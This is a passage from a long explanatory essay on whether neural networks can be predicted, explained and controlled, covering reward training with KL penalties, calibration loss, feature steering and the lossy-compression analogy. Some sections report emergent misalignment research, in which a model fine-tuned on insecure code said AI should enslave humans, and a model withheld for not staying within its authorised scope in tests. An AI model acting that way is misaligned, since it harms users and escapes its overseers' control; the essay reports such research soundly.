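Some people doubt that anyone can predict what a capable system will do without running it. In an essay about ChatGPT, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its result is to follow every step. For such processes, he writes, we can never guarantee that nothing unexpected will happen.

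Wolfram describes a trade-off between capability and trainability, rather than between predictive accuracy and control. Training works by picking up regularities, and a computationally irreducible process may have few of them. So the more fully a system uses its computing power, the harder it is to train.

This gives only limited support to the idea that accurate networks must be hard to control. ChatGPT's network was trainable, and Wolfram concludes that writing essays is a computationally shallower task than people had thought. He says that the process by which a network recognises cats may be irreducible, or that scientists may not have found the laws that summarise it. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he adds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that people can predict with limited effort. His remarks about ChatGPT concern a network that runs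 once per token with no loops inside. Reasoning models and looped designs like GPT-6 Astra's perform many more steps in sequence, so irreducibility may be a bigger problem for them.

Irreducibility hardly matters for a single decision, because anyone with the model can run it and see the output. But a guarantee has to cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can test them all.

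### What it costs to steer a predictor

For language models, the trade-off can be calculated. The first stage of training produces a predictive model, which gives each possible continuation x a probability p(x). In a common version of the later stages, a second model learns to score answers as human raters would. Training then raises this score, called the reward, but charges for moving away from the predictive model:

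objective = average reward − β × KL(q, p)

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

Here q(x) is the new model's probability for x, and KL divergence measures how far q is from p, in units called nats. The number β is the penalty for each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the best strategy would be to give all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, even if repeating it every time sounds unnatural.

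The objective is highest when

q*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting q* into the objective turns it into β × ln Z − β × KL(q, q*). The first term is the same for every q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so no other model can do better.

Suppose that 80% of the replies to angry complaints in the training data are rude and 20% are polite, and that p matches these frequencies. Raters give rude replies a reward of 0 and polite ones a reward of 1. With β = 1, the rude reply keeps its weight of 0.8 and the polite one gets 0.2 × e¹ = 0.54, so the new probability of a polite reply is 0.54 / 1.34 = 0.40. A lower β makes departures cheaper:

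| β | Probability of a polite reply | KL(q, p), in nats | Typical probability given to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.20 | 0 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 12% |

The last column shows the loss in predictive accuracy, calculated from the frequencies of real replies. The penalty in the objective is calculated from the new model's own frequencies, so the two differ somewhat. By either measure, a model can't both predict how people reply to complaints and be reliably polite. But a company that runs a helpline doesn't need a model that predicts rudeness, so this loss doesn't matter to it.

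The same formula can do more harm by making a model overconfident. Suppose the model gives its leading answer to a factual question a probability of 80%, and such answers are right 80% of the time. If raters reward the leading answer and β is 0.25, its probability rises to 99.5%. The leading answer hasn't changed, but its probability no longer reflects the fact that one such answer in five is wrong.

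These figures are minimums, and actual training often exceeds them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained much less reward than the formula allows for the same divergence. A simpler method, which draws several answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. In the complaints example, if the model draws 12 replies, the chance of having a polite one to send is 1 − 0.8¹², which is again 0.93. Part of the divergence therefore comes from the algorithms and could be avoided, though drawing 12 replies takes about 12 times as much computing as drawing one.

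The reward also only approximates what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which human raters agreed with one another just 68% and 72% of the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that explicit KL penalties can raise the measured reward at a given divergence without increasing what the reward was supposed to measure.

### Confidence after training on preferences

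A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. The first stage of training encourages calibration because the error measure is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. Rewarding the model for preferred answers doesn't encourage calibration in this way.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 22,267 factual questions before and after the later stages of training. They grouped the answers by the model's confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The gap rose for all five models, and for LLaMA-3.1-8B it rose from 1.8 to 26.2 percentage points.

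The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95% also rose, but it is unclear by how much. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50 to 1,768 in one set of results and from 92 to 924 in another. Part of the increase came from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues gave the trained Qwen model the same kind of bare prompt as the original model, the number fell from 924 to 378, still about four times the original 92. All of these models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial models.

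*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps to identify the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The original was fairly well calibrated, as was a version trained further on example answers, which uses the same kind of error measure as the original training. A third version, also trained on preferences between answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Common tests may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher if it always guesses.

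The damage is partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took models already trained with reinforcement learning (reward-based training) and trained them further on their own correct answers. This left an average gap of 3.4 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 13.5 points for a version that received more reinforcement learning instead. Users can also ask the model to state its confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which these statements were better calibrated than the trained models' probabilities.

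Training can also make models worse at predicting human behaviour in some situations. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of original and trained models on how well they predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in strategic games. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the original models beat the trained versions by nearly 10 to 1. The trained versions did better on one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training pulls models towards textbook solutions, which people follow less closely once they have a history of favours and grudges. This loss of accuracy matters to a social scientist who uses a chatbot to simulate people, even though the helpline company would not notice it.

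### Does understanding a network help to control it?

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes current training as guess-and-check, in which engineers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and try again. For example, a model trained on texts that solve maths problems in pirate-speak gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire can break a training update down into features and identify the pirate ones. It concedes that removing those features' directions from the update fails, because the model learns to express the same thing another way, but says other algorithms work for relatively simple behaviours.

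Earlier research gives reason for caution. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact shows where to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. One prompt asked for the city where the Space Needle is. To locate such a fact, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.92.
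2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but copy the recorded activations back into a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The layers that restore the most probability presumably carry the fact. Separately, Hase and colleagues used ROME, an editing method that changes the parameters of a single layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer.

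How strongly a layer carried a fact was a surprisingly poor guide to how well edits to that layer worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%. One reason may be that little variation was left to explain, since edits to any tested layer except the last had an average success score above 96%. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success.

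In the bank's network, for example, the applicant's refusal depended on B, because forcing B to zero leads to an approval. But raising the multiplier of A from 2 to 3, without changing B, also leads to an approval, with a score of 3 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Changing the cause of a decision is one way to change the decision, but changes elsewhere may work as well or better.

### Steering with features and with plain requests

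Once researchers have labelled a feature, they can also try to steer the model with it by increasing its strength during the forward pass. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts. Another language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

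| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

So the method that required no knowledge of the network's inside did best. Stronger steering also made models worse at following the user's instruction.

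Poor labels explain part of this result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features with tags people had put on forum posts, such as "baseball", instead of using labels written by a language model. These features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as prompting. More accurate knowledge of the features apparently brought more control. But they kept only the features that best matched a tag, and a user may want to steer toward a concept that has no such feature. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for checking labels than for products.

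Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because developers had trained these models to follow instructions. Trencseni's *Karpathy* (2025) reports that Karpathy, in a later talk, called the prompt the source code of "Software 3.0". Unlike ordinary source code, a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, and users can often write messages that make a model ignore its instructions.

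### Narrow training with broad effects

Further training can also change far more than its designers specified. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't mention them. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to those questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

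In the same study, the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally flawed, so the broad change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The researchers had specified the training data exactly but hadn't foreseen what the model would learn from it.

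Retraining can partly undo such changes. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored how models describe themselves on dimensions such as "harmful" and "dishonest". The average score was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 after harmful training on code or trivia, and 0.19 after corrective training. Models trained on harmful trivia recovered more than those trained on harmful code. These scores are self-reports, so they are weak evidence about behaviour.

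### Better behaviour without an explanation

Developers have nevertheless gained a great deal of control without explaining their models. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions, using example answers and human ratings. Raters preferred the answers of one of these versions, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers did not have to find the features or circuits responsible for following instructions. Researchers repaired calibration in the same way, by changing the training and measuring the result.

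Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests, but the results can't guarantee its behaviour. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests detected the problem, and OpenAI could still control whether to release the model.

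A test with no failures would also have left some doubt. If a model never oversteps in 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce 3,000 failures. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones.

### Where accuracy and control conflict

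Specifying what a model should do has become easier as models have become more accurate. Nobody can turn "be polite to customers" into a complete set of rules, but a language model can follow that request because it has learned what people count as polite from large amounts of text. For this kind of control, Karpathy's choice between 90% and 99% accuracy is misleading, because a model that predicted language poorly would also follow instructions poorly.

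The conflict is most serious when someone wants a guarantee, though this depends on the property they want to guarantee. If a short program can check the property, people can put that program around the network without explaining the network. A bank can block every loan above 50,000, whatever score the model gives. Korbak and colleagues describe the same idea for text, where every output that contains a curse word gets a probability of zero and the others keep their relative probabilities. If 1% of the original model's outputs contain a curse word, the new model's divergence from it is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Making polite replies 93% likely took 1.27 nats, and a polite reply still wasn't guaranteed.

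However, a short program can't check whether a reply is polite, or whether an AI agent with a vaguely worded task has done more than its user meant to allow. Someone who needs such a guarantee can narrow the task until a program can check it, for instance by letting the agent read files but not delete them. The agent then loses abilities its user may have wanted, even if its predictions remain as accurate.

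## The comparison with lossy compression

One popular explanation for why a network's parameters are so hard to read is that training compresses the data. Compression means storing data in less space. It is lossless if people can restore the original exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if part of the original is permanently lost, as with a JPEG photograph.

### The photocopier that changed the size of rooms

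*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a 2023 *New Yorker* essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, made the comparison famous. It begins with a German construction company that copied the floor plan of a house on a Xerox machine in 2013. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13.

The machine compressed each scanned page with a lossy method, storing one patch from each group of similar patches and printing it in place of the others. It had treated the three labels as similar enough to do this. The printed labels were wrong but sharp, so the builders didn't get the warning that a blurry label would have given them.

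Chiang then imagines someone who must store all the text on the web in 1% of the space it takes up. A program could keep the statistical regularities of the text and discard the exact words. It could then answer questions by giving the gist of the text in fluent sentences, and its mistakes would look as crisp as the copier's. He thinks this describes ChatGPT, and that the facts it makes up, usually called hallucinations, are the same kind of error.

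Chiang also explains why compression might require something like understanding. Suppose a file contains a million worked sums. A zip program would shrink it somewhat, but the smallest version would probably be a short calculator program, which could also do sums that aren't in the file. He didn't think language models had learned the rules of arithmetic. GPT-3 almost always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it was right only 10% of the time with five-digit numbers, and its errors suggested that it didn't carry the 1.

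### Why better prediction means a shorter file

Prediction and compression are more closely related than an analogy suggests. If a model gives an outcome the probability p, the ideal code records that outcome in

cost = −log₂ p bits

An outcome with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode, one with 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one with 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense because the lengths add up over a long text. After "The bank refused the", the model from the first section gave "loan" 73%, "mortgage" 27% and "banana" 0.5%, so these words take about 0.5, 1.9 and 7.7 bits.

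A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these costs:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 according to the model's probabilities. "Loan" gets 0 to 0.73, "mortgage" gets 0.73 to 0.995 and "banana" gets the rest.
2. Keep the part that belongs to the word in the real text, say "mortgage".
3. Divide that part in the same way for the next word, and continue to the end of the text.
4. Store a binary number that identifies the final part. If the text ends with "mortgage", the digits 110 are enough, because binary fractions that begin with 0.110 lie between 0.75 and 0.875.

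To restore the text, a program runs the same model, makes the same divisions and finds where the number falls. Rounding adds at most two bits to the whole compressed file. A surprising word makes the file longer but never causes an error, so the method is lossless.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out that the average of this cost is exactly the error measure used in the first stage of training. Lowering the error and shortening the file are therefore the same task. They tested several compressors on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

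| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general use) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

These numbers come from the paper's table of results, but its abstract gives Chinchilla better scores on photographs (43.4%) and speech (16.4%). By either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, more than doubled the size of both. Delétang and colleagues attribute the difference to the large model's ability to pick up patterns from the input as it goes along.

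The last column includes the size of the model itself. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so sending the model with the compressed gigabyte would mean sending 140 times as much data as the original. The method saves space only if the recipient already has the model or the file is enormous.

This also shows how the same model can be part of a lossless compressor and still be a lossy record of its training data. The compressed file contains corrections to the model's predictions, so a program with the model and the digits 110 can recover "mortgage". Without those digits, the program has only the model's probabilities, and a word picked from them will be "loan" 73% of the time. A chatbot runs without these corrections, so Chiang's comparison is about the parameters alone.

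### Three thousandths of a bit per token

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information the parameters can hold. They trained small models on random text, which contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. One token costs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits without the model, and a sequence costs 704 bits. The amount memorised is

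bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the trained model

The researchers enlarged the dataset until this amount stopped growing. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was around 3.6 bits per parameter, although each parameter was stored in 16 bits. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

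We can apply this to Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's preliminary audit. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of training. The first used over 30 trillion tokens, the second about 5 trillion, and the third hundreds of billions. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) gives the total as about 36 trillion.

32 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 115 billion bits, or about 14 gigabytes

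115 billion bits ÷ 36 trillion tokens = 0.003 bits per token

If a token averages four characters, the raw text takes 32 bits per token. The ratio is then about 10,000 to 1, far higher than the 100 to 1 that Chiang imagined.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain for a model of this size, because the models trained on random text had at most 20 million parameters. It also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with another family of small networks and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would give Qwen3-32B a capacity of only 3 gigabytes. But Qwen3-32B's parameters are 16 bits each, so they can't hold more than 64 gigabytes in total, or 0.014 bits per training token. The model must therefore have lost almost all the detail of its training text, whichever estimate is right.

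### Sharing makes parameters useful and hard to read

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. A model's predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They mention a theory that a model without room for every example has to share information between examples, and so learns patterns that apply to new ones. Something similar happens in "grokking", where a network memorises its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to get new cases right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the network usually becomes simpler by measures of description length when this happens. The network seems to replace its store of examples with something closer to Chiang's calculator.

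The bank's network shows how sharing parameters makes a model harder to read. If the bank recorded incomes and debts in 100 steps each, a table of all its decisions would have 10,000 one-bit entries. The network's nine parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 144 bits, about a seventieth of the space. Changing our applicant's entry in the table would affect nobody with different figures, but the network has no parameter that belongs to that applicant alone. As we saw, raising the constant in the last layer to approve one person also approved someone else.

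The table would be a poor explanation too, since the applicant's entry would read only "refuse". People who ask for a reason want a rule that covers other cases, and such a rule is itself a compressed description. So compression alone doesn't make a network opaque. Networks are hard to explain because training selects parameters that encode the text in few bits, whether or not they form parts that people can name. If two sets of parameters predict equally well and only one is readable, the error measure gives both the same score.

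A language model can use the same part to process very different texts. Claude 3.5 Haiku used its table entry for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" both to add numbers and to work out the year of a journal volume. If the superposition hypothesis is right, unrelated features can even share neurons. Reusing parts this way saves parameters, but anyone labeling a part then has to account for more cases.

### Robins, penguins and efficient categories

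People compress information too. The word "bird" covers thousands of species and leaves out most of what distinguishes them. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people's categories with those of more than 40 language models. It used data from psychology experiments in the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items, such as "robin" or "chair", fit 34 categories. For each model, a program grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words.

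The groups resembled the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models typically reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The match was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models, the correlation between such ratings and the similarity of the embeddings for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird", was below 0.2.

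Shani and colleagues then scored how efficient each set of categories was:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight animals in two groups of four, this is 1 bit, and with four groups of two, it is 2 bits. Smaller groups have less spread but take more bits, and a low L means a good compromise between the two. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep apparently inefficient detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

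The second half of this conclusion goes beyond the data. The program that formed the models' groups looks for groups with little spread, and spread is one of the two quantities in L. People developed their categories for purposes such as cooking, shopping and avoiding danger, so those categories are unlikely to score as well on L. In addition, the typicality test compared embeddings rather than answers, so a model might still answer correctly when asked whether a robin is a typical bird.

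Still, the result is a reason to be careful with labels. A researcher might label a group of activations "birds" and then assume that the model treats penguins as a borderline case. That assumption could be wrong even if the label correctly identifies which animals belong to the group, and people are most likely to need explanations for unusual cases like penguins.

It is unclear whether efficient compression makes a model more capable. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, found that a different measure did predict performance. They asked how much of the information that activations hold about the preceding text is useful for predicting what follows:

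optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

Here X is the preceding text, Z the activations and Y the text that follows. A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations keep only information relevant to the text that follows. During the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model, the activations first gained information about the coming text and then slowly lost information about the input that didn't help predict it. Across six families of open models, those with a higher ratio tended to score better on six benchmarks.

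The two results can both be true, since one concerns groups of single words and the other concerns activations on running text. Because most long passages occur only once, Conklin and colleagues had to estimate the information mainly from single tokens, with some checks on sequences of up to four tokens. They acknowledge earlier work which found that networks can generalise without a compression phase.

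### How short can an explanation be?

An explanation of a network is a compressed description too, so one can ask how short that description can be. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects, but that nobody could describe briefly how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog.

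They suggest that this depends on the task. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows how many rules a player would need, and any short list leaves out a lot. How much a short list covers depends on how quickly the rules become less important. If each rule is half as important as the one before, the first three cover 87.5% of the total. If instead there are a million rules, and the second is half as important as the first, the third a third as important, and so on, the top 100 cover only 36%.

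Much of what a capable model needs to know may be facts that no principle generates, so the model has to store them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. A physicist can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but a network's neurons are not. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn instead of what the finished parameters mean.

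The essay dates from 2019, before researchers could label most neurons or trace an answer through a large model. Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard, since for them a useful description would let programmers write a powerful network without training it. An applicant who was refused a loan needs far less than that. But the training code wouldn't help the applicant, because the same code with different loan records could have produced a network that approved the loan.

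Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns Rudin's point that no explanation of a whole model can be completely faithful into a theorem about short explanations. He defines a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model. If the explanation is shorter than the model's complexity by more than a small constant, it must give a different output from the model for at least one input. This is because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would itself be a program for the model, and shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

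The theorem doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. It could be wrong on one prompt in a trillion or on half of them. Rao also makes a stronger claim about random functions, which answer yes or no to each input by the toss of a coin. He states that almost any explanation shorter than the full table of answers is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be true as stated, because an explanation that copied three quarters of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong for only about an eighth. His proof works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length. Trained networks also aren't random functions, since they would be useless if their answers followed no pattern.

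Rao notes that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model. The bank's network is an example. Whenever both neurons are above zero, as they are for our applicant, its nine parameters reduce to two:

score = 2.5 × income − 4 × debts

This formula gives −0.5 for the applicant and is exact for everyone in the same region, but it can fail outside that region. For someone who earns 4,000 and owes 1,000, it gives 0.6, an approval, but the network's score is −0.4. So the short formula has to come with a statement of where it applies.

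Rao argues that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. That would be a problem for a law that required a short imitation of a whole model, but the American credit rules require only the main reasons for a single refusal. Under the theorem, those reasons can be both short and true.

### Concentrated juice

Some computer scientists objected to Chiang's essay soon after it appeared. In *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), Lance Fortnow argues that a JPEG is meant to restore one particular picture, whereas ChatGPT doesn't need to restore any particular text. Many different Wikipedia articles could be written on a topic, and some would be better than the real one. In his comparison, training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the chatbot adds new randomness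 when it writes.

Fortnow connects this to a way of describing data in two parts. A short program p describes a set of m similar items, and a further log₂ m bits pick out one of them:

length of p + log₂ m ≈ length of the shortest description of the item

For example, the description "a shuffled pack of 52 cards" is short, but specifying the order of one particular pack takes 226 bits. Someone who keeps only the description can't restore the original order, but they can shuffle another pack, which is just as good for a game of cards.

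The example also shows when Fortnow's objection fails. If a player has bet on the top card, a different order is no substitute. Similarly, a chatbot can reword an article and keep it accurate, but replacing a date of birth with another plausible date makes it wrong. Chiang makes much the same distinction, accepting restatement in different words but not fabrication. A commenter on Fortnow's post defended Chiang by suggesting that the "original picture" is the knowledge in the text, not its exact characters.

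The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts the comparison in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, but doubts that it addresses the right question. He treats both JPEG and language models as ways to replace one probability distribution with a similar one that has a shorter description. The replacement can fail to match the original by omitting things that were likely in it, or by making likely things that weren't in it. The second kind of mismatch is a defect in a photograph, but in a language model it produces good sentences that nobody has written before as well as false statements. Cho wants to know which ingredients of training make this mismatch useful so often, and calling the model "lossy" doesn't explain that.

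### Testing the comparison's predictions

The comparison correctly predicts that a model will lack many details, and that fluent wording doesn't show that a detail is right. With 0.003 bits per token, a fact that appeared once in the training data is unlikely to survive. But the comparison doesn't predict what a model does when a fact is missing. The copier had to print something in each room, while a language model can decline to answer, and whether it does depends partly on its later training.

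Chiang also expected that someone looking for an exact sequence of words in a model wouldn't find it. This is right for most of the training text, but the amount stored varies widely around the average of 0.003 bits per token. At Chinchilla's rate of compression on Wikipedia, a four-character token takes about 2.7 bits, so 14 gigabytes could hold about 43 billion tokens word for word, or one in 800 of Qwen3's training tokens. Passages that occur thousands of times are the most likely to be kept word for word, and Nguyen lists repeating training data among the behaviours that researchers can reliably expect of language models.

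An exact match still doesn't prove that a model stored the passage, because the words may have been predictable from what came before. Morris and colleagues gave models the first part of a passage and checked whether they completed it correctly. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models completed unseen passages almost as often as passages they had been trained on.

In his essay, Chiang proposed his own test of the comparison. Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades it, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep machine-written text out of GPT-4's training data. If models ever produced text good enough to train new models, he wrote, the comparison would "no longer be applicable". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says that Qwen's developers increased the share of synthetic (computer-generated) data in the second stage of training. This counts against the comparison, but less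 than it seems to, because developers can select which text to keep. If a model writes ten solutions to a sum and a program discards the wrong ones, the remaining text is more accurate than the model, because the checking added information that the model's output didn't have.

Mathematics is harder to explain as lossy compression. Chiang's evidence from GPT-3's arithmetic is out of date, and Nguyen wrote in 2026 that models can solve research-level mathematics problems. If nobody had solved a problem before, the model had no solution to blur. A single false step ruins a proof, so a mixture of two proofs is usually not a proof. This weakens one reply Chiang might make, that the model interpolates between published proofs much as an image program fills in a missing pixel from its neighbours. Models that solve such problems typically write long chains of thought, and their later training rewarded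 correct answers rather than closeness to existing text, so that stage doesn't compress the web in any obvious sense.

New proofs fit the calculator version of the comparison better, in which a program compresses examples by finding the rules behind them and can then go beyond the examples. But models don't apply such rules consistently. Nguyen adds that models able to do research mathematics have also claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This may be the kind of error the copier made, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 when software versions and book sections are numbered. "Blurred copy" describes that mistake quite well but describes the proofs badly, even though the same model can produce both.

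The comparison is most misleading about opacity. A JPEG file looks like gibberish to a person, but engineers designed the format and published it, so anyone can look up what each number in the file stands for and which part of the picture it affects. Training produces a network's parameters without a description of what each one does. Heavy compression explains why one parameter affects so many answers, but we can't infer from it whether a readable description of the network's format exists. Researchers are trying to find out by labeling neurons and tracing circuits.

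## Other comparisons: organisms, brains, compiled programs and debts

Besides compressed files, people compare neural networks with black boxes, plants, brains, computer programs without source code, alchemy, early steam engines and unpaid debts. Each comparison suggests why networks are hard to explain and what people could do about it, but each is inaccurate in some way.

### Black boxes and glass boxes

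A black box is a device whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inside they can't. If a network is a black box, the obstacle to explaining it is a lack of access. Most outsiders face this obstacle. The refused applicant can't see the bank's network, and researchers outside Anthropic can't see Claude's parameters. They can test the model from outside, as LIME does, or demand access to it.

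But people who already have access to the model often can't explain it either. In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies image models and was about to join Goodfire, says he thinks of a network as a "glass box" instead: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." The European ruling on credit scores fits this comparison better, because handing over the algorithm would not have been a sufficient explanation, so secrecy wasn't the only obstacle. For the applicant, though, the model is still a black box, and the glass box comparison doesn't show how to find the meaning.

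### Grown like a plant

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Chris Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, uses the same image on an O'Reilly podcast because developers don't know what methods a model learns in training. His colleague Josh Batson makes the same point on Lawfare's podcast, using the example of the model that planned its rhymes although nobody had told it to.

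In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares training a model to gardening. A gardener chooses the soil, the seeds and the amount of water, but can't direct the growth. Engineers choose the data, the objective and the network's design, but usually not the features and circuits that develop. The comparison helps people who find it odd that anyone could make something without understanding it. Trott doesn't know how a toaster oven works but assumes that someone does, and it is natural to assume the same about ChatGPT.

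The word "grown" doesn't specify what is unknown. Trott prefers to say directly that engineers know what they trained a model to do, and how, but often don't know why it can do other things or how it does them. He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. To their surprise, it also learns to drive. They can see every cog, but they don't know which ones steer it.

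A network is easier to study than a plant. Developers can save a copy at any stage of training, go back to it, remove some of the data and train again. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that people have perfect information about what happens inside a network, while in most natural sciences getting the information is a major obstacle. Comparing a network to a plant may also make developers seem less responsible than they are. A gardener isn't responsible for the shape of a leaf, but a bank that trains a model on its past loans is responsible for choosing those records.

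If networks are like organisms, researchers should study them by experiment. Ameisen says researchers switch off parts of a model to learn what those parts do, as they would with a mouse but not usually with an ordinary program. Futurism quotes Batson calling the work "very much a biological type of analysis". *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah's team, suggests judging claims about a network as scientists judge claims about nature, by whether observations could prove them wrong. The comparison with growing things also suggests studying how a network developed, as Cammarata did with the neuron for "do it yourself".

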